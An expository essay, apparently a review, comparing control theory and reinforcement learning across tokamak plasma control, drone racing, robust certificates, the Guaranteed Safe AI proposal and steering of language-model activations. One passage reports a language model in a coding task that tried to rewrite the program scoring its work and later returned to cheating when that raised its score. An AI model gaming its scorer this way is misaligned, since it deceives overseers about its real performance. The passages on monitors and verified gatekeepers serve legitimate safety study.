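| Fixed first | Convergence to the target, with the voltage within 2 volts of its resting value | A reward for matching the desired plasma current, position and shape |
| Knowledge of the plant | The terms in its equations, but not their weights | A physics simulator, with uncertain plasma properties varied between runs |
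| Data | 50 measurements for the model, then sampled states and counterexamples | Runs from 5,000 simulators in parallel |
| Horizon | None, since a condition on the rate of change of V covers all time | Runs of up to 1 second, in which a reward 7 milliseconds ahead counts half |
| Network | 80 neurons in one layer, with the target and voltage limit built in | Any network that computes an action within 50 microseconds |
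| End of training | When the solver finds no violation | Typically after one to three days |
| Evidence | A stability argument for the fitted model | Errors measured on the real machine |

Hu and colleagues assumed that each of the ball's three equations is a weighted sum of six known terms. With noiseless data, six suitable measurements would be enough to find the weights by solving linear equations. They then trained the controller and a Lyapunov function V against counterexamples until dReal found no violation outside a small region around the target. Inside that region, they used the linearised loop and a limit on how far the true loop can curve away from the linearised one. They estimated that limit from dense samples, so this last step is not a proof.

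The levitation experiment was a simulation that used data from randomly drawn states. On real hardware, collecting this data would require a working controller to hold the unstable ball near those states.

Degrave and colleagues needed only a simulator that returns the next state and a reward, so new tasks were easy to set up. To hold two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, they changed the simulated starting state and the reward, and the new network held both for the whole 200-millisecond test. Hu and colleagues would have to repeat the proof as well as the training to move the ball to another height. However, the tokamak results cover only the discharges in the experiments, and Degrave and colleagues left a mathematical analysis of the loop's robustness to future work.

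### Given, tuned or derived

Degrave and colleagues chose a small feedforward policy network, which has no memory, largely because the tokamak's control computer had only 50 microseconds to compute each action. Researchers in both fields often take a form as given and then analyse what it can do. Doyle showed that the LQG regulator has no guaranteed margins, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved their bound on imitation for smooth policies without memory.

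The designers chose other parts of the tokamak design by trial and error. The critic runs only during training, so it can be larger than the policy. A recurrent critic with about 718,000 parameters led to better policies than feedforward critics with up to 3.4 million. Vernade and colleagues link this preference for experiment to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough computation eventually outperform hand-designed features.

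Control engineers also rely on experience for much of their architecture. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, observe that engineers typically use control theory to design components of a larger system that others have laid out with little or no theory.

A required property can also determine the form. Suppose that a constant wind w pushes the running example, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w. To rest at zero, the controller must output −w there. A controller without memory that sees only x has a single output at x = 0, so it can't do this for every w. With u = −0.6x and w = 0.02, for example, the state settles at 0.05. More training cannot remove this error for all winds, but a running sum of past states can:

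z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t), u(t) = −0.6x(t) − 0.1z(t).

The sum z stops changing only when x is zero, and this loop is stable, so the state converges to zero for any constant w. Control engineers call this integral action, the "I" in PID control, where the action combines the error, its running sum and its rate of change.

Degrave and colleagues reported constant errors in some plasma quantities and suggested that a policy with memory might fix them. Their network received 92 measurements, so the one-dimensional argument does not prove that it needed memory. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues gave the network the error and its running sum as extra inputs, which substantially reduced the long-term bias in the plasma current. They also redesigned the reward, which improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation. Separately,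 they cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Tests on TCV supported the simulated results.

Here, reinforcement learning researchers based part of an architecture on a control requirement. Youla-based policies and reward machines built from temporal-logic formulas also get their form from the required property.

### Deriving the layers

The same choice arises for the control architecture. Matni and colleagues describe a three-layer pattern that recurs in aircraft, robots and power grids. A slow top layer makes discrete decisions, such as which place to visit next. A middle layer plans a trajectory, and a fast bottom layer tracks it and rejects disturbances.

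They derive these layers from one problem: find a controller whose trajectories satisfy a temporal-logic formula, obey the plant's equations, and keep the state and action within limits. In their example, a wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of a square room and then its upper right corner. The derivation has three steps:

1. Divide the room into a 14-by-14 grid, and add a second description of the motion as a sequence of moves between cells. The real robot must be in the planned cell at the planned time.
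2. Add a planned trajectory as a further copy of the motion, which must agree with both the cells and the real state.
3. Relax the requirement that the copies agree exactly. Each layer can then solve its own problem and try to keep the disagreement small.

Standard methods of trajectory planning and feedback control emerge as ways of reducing the disagreement.

The derivation can produce different architectures, depending on how the problem is split. Matni and colleagues call their own split a set of "architectural design choices". They also assume an exact model without disturbances, and describe how to treat uncertainty in layered systems as an important open problem.

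Relaxing the agreement between layers raises the question of how much disagreement the whole system can tolerate. An assume-guarantee contract makes this explicit. Each layer promises a certain behaviour, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. In the running example, let gusts be at most 0.02 and the motor's push at most 0.1. A planner chooses a reference r with its own action v, so that r(t+1) = 1.2r(t) + v(t), and a tracker applies

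u = v − 0.6(x − r).

The tracking error then shrinks by 40% each step before the latest gust is added, so an error of at most 0.05 stays within 0.05. Correcting it takes a push of up to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The tracker can therefore guarantee |x − r| ≤ 0.05 as long as the planner never uses a push of more than 0.07. Keeping r constant takes a push of 0.2|r|, so the planner can hold references up to |r| = 0.35.

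Two people can now design the layers separately. If the planner is designed without the assumption and uses the motor's full 0.1, it can plan to rest at 0.5, but one outward gust takes the state to 0.52, where the motor can no longer stop the drift. The contract also limits the planner, and a weaker tracker limits it more because it needs a larger reserve. With gain 0.3 instead of 0.6, the error can reach 0.2 and the planner can hold references only up to 0.2.

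*A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) extends contracts to layers that use different kinds of model. Its example is a vehicle that must keep returning to base, gather and recharge between visits, and never enter a danger zone. The top layer works with a finite list of regions, the middle layer with points at fixed time intervals, and the bottom layer with continuous motion. One interface requires the vehicle to stay within δ of the straight lines between planned points, and within ε of each point at its scheduled time. If every layer meets its contract, the vehicle meets the specification.

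Some researchers want learning systems to adopt this kind of theory. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) suggest that layered, distributed control could make robots more flexible and robust. They point to the motor system, which works over milliseconds in the spinal cord and plans over much longer times in the cortex. One participant, Carmen Amo Alonso, titled a statement "Control architectures are fundamental in learning systems". The comparison with biology makes layers promising, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular robot benefits from them.

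### A better objective in drone racing

The strongest experimental case against an intermediate layer comes from drone racing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared reinforcement learning with two layered designs. In trajectory tracking, a planner spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, and a predictive controller follows it point by point. In contouring control, the controller follows a path but chooses its own timing. The learned policy had neither a trajectory nor a path. At each step its reward was

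|g − p(t−1)| − |g − p(t)| − 0.01|ω|,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. A collision cost 10 and finishing earned 10.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for design or training. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful attempts.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
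|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Song and colleagues then tested whether the learning algorithm or its objective explained the better performance. A policy trained on the predictive controller's tracking cost tracked less accurately than that controller, and both failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained with the same algorithm on the gate reward passed every gate in that simulator, even though the simulator was not randomly varied during training. This supports their conclusion that reinforcement learning did better because it optimised a better objective, since it did worse than the predictive controller when both optimised the tracking cost.

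Even the better objective only approximates lap time. Between two gates, the distance terms add up to the same total at any speed, so the incentive to go fast comes mainly from discounting, which makes early progress worth more. Discounting helps to express the task here, although it can destabilise a control loop that has to settle at a target.

The failure of trajectory tracking also resembles the broken contract in the running example. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, so the tracker has none left to correct errors. Earlier researchers had solved this by planning with a lower thrust limit. Their real drone then succeeded every time, but took 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control, hand-tuned for reliability, took 5.8 seconds. Layers can therefore work in this task if the planner leaves some thrust in reserve, but a fixed reserve slows the drone on every part of the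 track. The learned policy could instead trade speed against safety at each point, and it did pass further from the gate edges than a policy trained to track the fastest trajectory.

With a more powerful drone, the learned policy completed all 15 test laps, reached 108 km/h and beat three professional pilots. Training took ten minutes on a workstation. A motion-capture system supplied almost perfect measurements of the drone's position and speed, so the experiments provide little evidence about racing with onboard cameras. They also report success rates without establishing a set of starting states from which the drone is certain to finish. That is enough for a race, where a crash means losing a lap and a drone, but it would be a poor basis for flying near people.

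### One network for the tokamak, and a partial return to layers

Tokamak engineers usually divide magnetic control among several loops. Some keep the plasma in place and regulate its current, while another corrects its shape using a real-time estimate of the magnetic field. Degrave and colleagues replaced all of these with one network that set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller still formed the plasma before the network took over.

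In a test that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the average error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. When the reward covered only position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma without the usual vertical instability. A separate shape controller with a fixed target would have ruled out that solution.

On another tokamak, HL-3, a learned policy from *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model...* (2024) controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds and held its position about as well as PID control. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the shape estimate and the PID loops of a larger American machine with a single network. One of the first policies kept the plasma centred but let its outer edge move much closer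 to the wall when the heating was stronger than in the reference discharge. After the team changed how the simulator varied plasma pressure during training, new policies kept the shape within 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm. The network's accuracy depended on which conditions the training had covered.

A 2026 experiment on TCV returned to a layered architecture. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) question whether end-to-end reinforcement learning policies transfer from simulation to the machine and whether they are compatible with protecting the hardware. Five of these researchers had also worked on the 2022 paper.

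Like Matni and colleagues, they start from a single optimisation problem: choose coil voltages that minimise the shape error over a whole discharge. They then assume that a fast inner controller makes the coil currents follow their targets, and that currents in the vessel walls are negligible. Under these assumptions the past no longer matters, and the problem can be solved separately at each moment by finding the coil currents whose magnetic field gives the desired shape. A neural network approximates the solution quickly enough for real-time use. It sends current targets to classical controllers, which stabilise the plasma and enforce the machine's limits.

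This design shaped the plasma better than the usual method of computing the coil currents before the discharge, although it had no direct feedback from the measured shape. In simulation, one network handled a wide range of shapes. The architecture may fail when operators ramp down the plasma, because its derivation relies on an assumption about the vessel walls that is more reasonable while the plasma is steady.

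### A learned planner over adaptive joints

In Vernade and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, adaptive joint controllers enabled a learned policy to recover after the damping in the joints halved. When the policy chose joint angles but a fixed controller computed the torques instead of an adaptive one, performance after the change was only slightly better than with no lower layer, so most of the recovery came from letting the lower controller adapt.

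The equation of a single joint shows what has to adapt. Let the joint angle θ obey

θ̈ + 2ζωθ̇ + ω²θ = u,

where ζ is the damping, ω the joint's natural frequency and u the torque divided by the joint's inertia. If the controller's output includes a term kθ̇, the damping coefficient of the loop becomes 2ζω − k. Halving ζ lowers it from 2ζω to ζω when k = 0, and changing k to −ζω restores it.

The adaptive controller is not given ζ. It compares each joint's motion with the prediction of a model fitted to 200,000 steps from before the change, and adjusts k to reduce the difference. For linear plants, a Lyapunov argument supports this kind of adaptation if some setting of the gains can reproduce the model's behaviour. A linear model cannot predict a running robot's impacts with the ground, so Vernade and colleagues restarted the model from the robot's true state at every step. They acknowledge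 that the guarantee from the linear case no longer holds with these restarts.

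## How far do the guarantees reach?

Like the guarantee for adaptive control, every proof about a learned controller holds only under certain conditions. It usually assumes that the plant's equations are right to within a stated error, that disturbances stay below a bound, and that the controller knows the state and acts at a fixed rate. It also assumes that the specification describes what its author wanted. Any of these assumptions can be false for the real machine even when the proof is correct.

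### When the plant differs from the model

In the running example, suppose an engineer knows only that the growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and that the motor delivers between 80% and 120% of the commanded force. With the expert's gain of 0.3, the loop factor on the assumed plant is 0.9. But if the growth factor is 1.3 and the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded force, the loop factor is 1.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.06, and the state diverges. With a gain of 0.6, the loop factors at the four extreme combinations range from 0.38 to 0.82. Every other combination gives a loop factor within that range, so checking these four is enough to prove that V(x) = |x| falls by at least 18% per step on every plant the engineer considers possible.

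Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, use the same idea for continuous-time plants. They look for a single function V that proves both convergence and safety. Let θ₁ to θₙ be the extreme combinations of the uncertain parameters. V is a robust control Lyapunov barrier function if, for some positive c and λ,

- V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else;
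- V ≤ c at every safe state, and V > c at every unsafe state;
- at every state except the goal, some single action makes V change at a rate of at most −λV under all of θ₁ to θₙ.

A run that starts at a safe state has V ≤ c, and V then only falls, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The equations must depend linearly on the uncertain parameters, as they do in many cases of uncertain inertia, damping or friction. The rate of change of V for any plant in the range is then a weighted average of the rates at the extremes, so it too is at most −λV. The guarantee therefore holds without identifying the plant's parameters, even if they drift during a run, as long as they stay in the range.

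The theorem applies to a V that meets the conditions at every state. Dawson and colleagues train V as a neural network on random states, and their plots show small, scattered violations between those states. They cite a theory in which small enough violations cause only temporary overshoots, but they admit that good test results don't replace verification. Their controller also relaxes the conditions, with a penalty, whenever no action satisfies them all.

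The results below are therefore measurements. In each simulation, Dawson and colleagues drew the plant's parameters at random from the allowed range. They compared their controller with a robust predictive controller that planned at intervals of 0.1 seconds.

| Plant | Safe runs, learned certificate | Safe runs, predictive control | Time per action, learned certificate | Time per action, predictive control |
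|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 100% | 100% | 10 ms | 316 ms |
| Drone landing, with a learned model of ground effect | 100% | 100% | 13 ms | 247 ms |
| Segway | 100% | 21% | 4 ms | 215 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | 83% | 53% | 19 ms | 277 ms |
| Satellite rendezvous | 100% | 39% | 8 ms | 187 ms |

Every run would have been safe if the certificate were valid, so the planar quadrotor's control loop must have violated one of the theorem's conditions. The comparison also favours the learned method somewhat, because the predictive controller used only linearised models and a rough allowance for the uncertain parameters.

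An engineer can guard against a larger model error by widening the range, but only up to a point. If the motor in the running example might deliver no force, the state can grow under every gain, so no certificate exists.

### Gusts, sensors and timing

With gain 0.3 and a motor limited to 1, the state in the running example stays between −3 and 3 under gusts of up to 0.3. If the state is at the edge of that band, a single outward gust of 2.4 can push it to 5.1, and beyond 5 the motor alone can't bring it back. Robust analysis shows how the band widens as the assumed gusts grow, but an engineer has to estimate the actual size of the gusts from data.

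Sensor errors can make a safety filter fail in the same way. One example is the filter that lets the distance to the boundary |x| = 0.5 shrink by at most half in a step, with a motor limited to 0.1. At x = 0.5 the filter should command −0.1. If the sensor reads 0.47, the filter accepts −0.079, and the next state is 0.521, where the motor is too weak to stop the drift. A robust filter would use the worst state consistent with the reading. If the engineer knows that the sensor errs by at most 0.03, that state is 0.5, and the filter commands the full −0.1.

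Timing matters most for aggressive controllers. Gain 1.2 brings the state to zero in one step. If the computer updates the action only every second step and holds it in between, the state after two steps is 1.44x − 2.2 × 1.2x = −1.2x, and the loop diverges. With gain 0.6, the state after two steps is 0.12x, and the loop converges. In tests by Dawson and colleagues, the predictive controller took 187 to 337 milliseconds to make each decision, but decisions were due every 100 milliseconds. They ran the simulation slower than real time to give the controller enough time, and noted that the delay would make it fail on a real machine.

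### A proof of the wrong thing

A controller can perfectly satisfy a specification that is wrong or incomplete, just as it can maximise a wrong reward. When Dawson and colleagues lengthened the predictive controller's interval from 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the three-dimensional quadrotor's average distance from its goal rose from 0.1 to 63.6. Every run still counted as safe, because the safety limits did not require the quadrotor to reach its goal.

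Formal notation does not prevent such mistakes. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey, point out that the phrase "as desired" is ambiguous until someone states the requirement in a formal model. Their example is an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy. The survey prints this requirement as

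□ busy ⇒ ¬ inside,

where □ means "always", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". By the usual convention, □ applies only to the term directly after it. The formula then means that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts in another room satisfies this whatever it does later. The intended requirement needs brackets: □(busy ⇒ ¬ inside). The caption makes the meaning clear to a human reader, but a verifier would check the formula.

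Engineers usually notice during design if a specification is too strict, because no controller satisfies it. A specification that is too weak may be harder to notice than a faulty reward, because the verifier still returns a proof, which gives engineers a reason to stop looking. A faulty reward at least produces behaviour that people can watch, since training pushes the controller towards whatever the reward favours.

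That behaviour may appear late, though. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a coding task in which a language model could rewrite the program that scored its work. The model tried this from the outset and failed, then turned to solving the problems, so a check halfway through would have found honest work. It went back to cheating once that raised its score more than getting better at the problems would.

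People can read a specification separately from the controller. They can also use a tool to generate runs that satisfy it, and look for one they would reject. A run in which the robot walks into a busy meeting would expose the missing brackets. Reading a reward is less informative because its effect depends on the plant, the discount factor and the other terms, as the satellite example showed. Mistakes are probably easier to find in a specification than in a reward, but also easier to overlook if the reader trusts the proof.

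### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof from controllers to advanced AI systems in general. Their approach requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In control terms, these are a plant model, a set of allowed states and a certificate checker. The AI system's outputs would have to pass the verifier before affecting the world, much as a learned controller's actions pass through a safety filter.

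*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, summarises the argument for it. Developers now mostly look for examples of unsafe behaviour and patch what they find, but they cannot test every input and every future use, so testing cannot give a rigorous, quantified guarantee. Society demands more than this from aircraft and nuclear power plants, and should demand the same of AI systems above some level of risk or capability. Under the approach, a monitor would compare the world model with incoming data and hand control to a trusted backup if the two diverged. Researchers at the University of York ask for similar checks when visibility drops or road conditions leave the expected range, and say the system must also work out how the change affects safe operation.

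Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission, so the proof did not cover most of the risk.

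Dickson also argues that the worst harms are hard to state formally. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and the developer of a chatbot can't know where its answers will end up. Finally, the data for a detailed world model do not exist. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more briefly in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the framework moves the problem into the world model, whose accuracy someone still has to establish. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly.

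The published reply is that a world model must be true but need not be exact. A model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value, and that limit may be enough for the proof. Control engineers use ranges in the same way, such as when they assume a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3. On biological risk, Dickson had argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole body. The reply instead proposes checking only whether the virus could enter human cells, and accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

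*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs can be enough even if, as critics object, they cover only short periods. The verifier may only have to show that a cautious backup controller could still recover the system after the next step or two. The paper concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other well-understood, non-chaotic systems.

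The reply answers the demand for exact models and complete data, but not the objection that someone has to establish the bounds. No proof shows that a real motor always delivers at least 80% of its force, and a monitor helps only if the error shows up in the data early enough for the backup to act. The check on viruses also replaces "harmless" with the narrower "cannot enter human cells", which leaves out the harms Dickson listed that do not depend on infection. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write a model for a given application that is loose enough to be true and tight enough to prove something useful. Both sides agree that nobody can currently do this for open-ended conversation.

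### The programme in 2026

The British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) has backed the idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. ARIA planned to train specialised AI systems to build world models and proofs, but stopped that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and many of the required abilities seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

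In May 2026, the new programme director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA moved £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models and check proofs. The programme had also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

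A computer program is a system of symbols, so Dickson's main objection is weakest in cybersecurity. ARIA gives different reasons for starting there, namely that the need is urgent and results come back faster than from physical systems. The thesis also lists energy grids and clinical trials as intended uses, but offers no evidence yet on whether the approach works for them. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, people will need to audit the specifications and the assumptions around them most carefully.

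### A language model as the plant

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone treat the AI model itself as the plant, instead of modelling the world around it. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. To choose the next token, it passes a list of numbers for each existing token through a stack of layers. These numbers are called activations. If the layer number ℓ plays the part of time and the activations h are the state, then

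h(ℓ+1) = B(h(ℓ) + u(ℓ)),

where B is the next layer and u is a correction that a controller adds. Slower loops surround this one: the model appends a token and runs again, and finished answers prompt replies from a user or another program.

A set that the state should not leave can now be defined through a feature of the text, such as how negative it is. A linear sensor estimates the feature as ζ = w·h + b, and the user chooses an allowed band. When ζ exceeds the upper limit ζ_max, the smallest correction that restores it is

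u = (ζ_max − ζ) w / |w|².

The controller applies the same closed-form safety filter to activations, and leaves them unchanged when the sensor reading is inside the band. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), the reading is 10. If the limit is 5, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8) to h, which moves h to (1.4, 0.2) and the reading to exactly 5.

Simple algebra proves that the reading is in the band after each correction, but this proof does not cover the text. The sensor is fitted to labelled examples on the assumption that the feature is roughly linear in the activations, and the controller treats each layer separately. The evidence that the method changes behaviour is experimental. On the language model Llama-3-8B, the method reduced negativity while the text stayed about as natural as before. On the robot policy π0.5, it slowed the simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

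Amo Alonso and Pavone explain how generative models differ from the plants of classical control. These models have billions or trillions of parameters, are strongly nonlinear, and consist of several nested processes that run at different speeds. Because the number of layers is finite, convergence as time goes to infinity has no direct meaning across layers, although staying within a set does. When a model generates text, its state also grows longer with every token.

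In other respects the inner loop suits control theory better than a robot does. The weights are known exactly, and a controller can read and change every activation, so the model error and faulty sensors discussed earlier are of little concern for the network itself. The specification is harder, because the property people care about is not one of the numbers in the state.

Even convergence can be a defect. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe the transformer, the architecture of most language models, as a discretised consensus algorithm, in which values move towards agreement. If two values each move a quarter of the way towards the other at every layer, their difference halves each time, and after 24 layers almost none of it remains. If this happened to the tokens in a language model, the model would lose the distinctions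 between words. Amo Alonso and Pavone report a proof that limits how fast this can happen if each layer passes enough of its input directly to its output. They also report that the tokens in two trained models became nearly identical when experimenters reduced this direct path to almost zero.

During training, a language model usually predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so an early error changes everything that follows. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this to fitting a plant model to data recorded without the controller, because such a model can predict well and still fail when the controller is running. They know of no work that extends the guarantees of closed-loop identification to text generation.

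For the outer loop, where a user tries to steer the model through conversation, they describe a statistical test of which outcomes are reachable. The experimenter divides the possible values of a feature into Q cells and runs J conversations with randomly chosen interventions. By the arithmetic used for test runs without a failure, but allowing for all the cells, the experimenter needs at least

J = ln(δ/Q) / ln(1 − ε)

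conversations, and no fewer than Q, to have probability 1 − δ of finding every cell that a conversation reaches with probability ε or more. With ten cells and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 104 conversations. In a test of whether a user could control the formality of answers from Gemma3-4B, a small language model, the outcomes reachable from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half the range after five turns.

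Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the remaining outcomes as certified unreachable. Their calculation supports only the weaker claim that random interventions of the tested kind seldom produce these outcomes. A user who searches for such an outcome may still find it, so the test is better suited to questions about ordinary use than to requirements that something never happen.

Nobody has yet combined the controllers for the separate loops into one design with a shared guarantee. Amo Alonso and Pavone list this as an open problem, because a correction in one loop changes the conditions under which the others work. The controller in the outermost loop receives only the model's outputs and has no model of how the world will respond to them. A guarantee there would need the kind of world model that Dickson doubts anyone can build.
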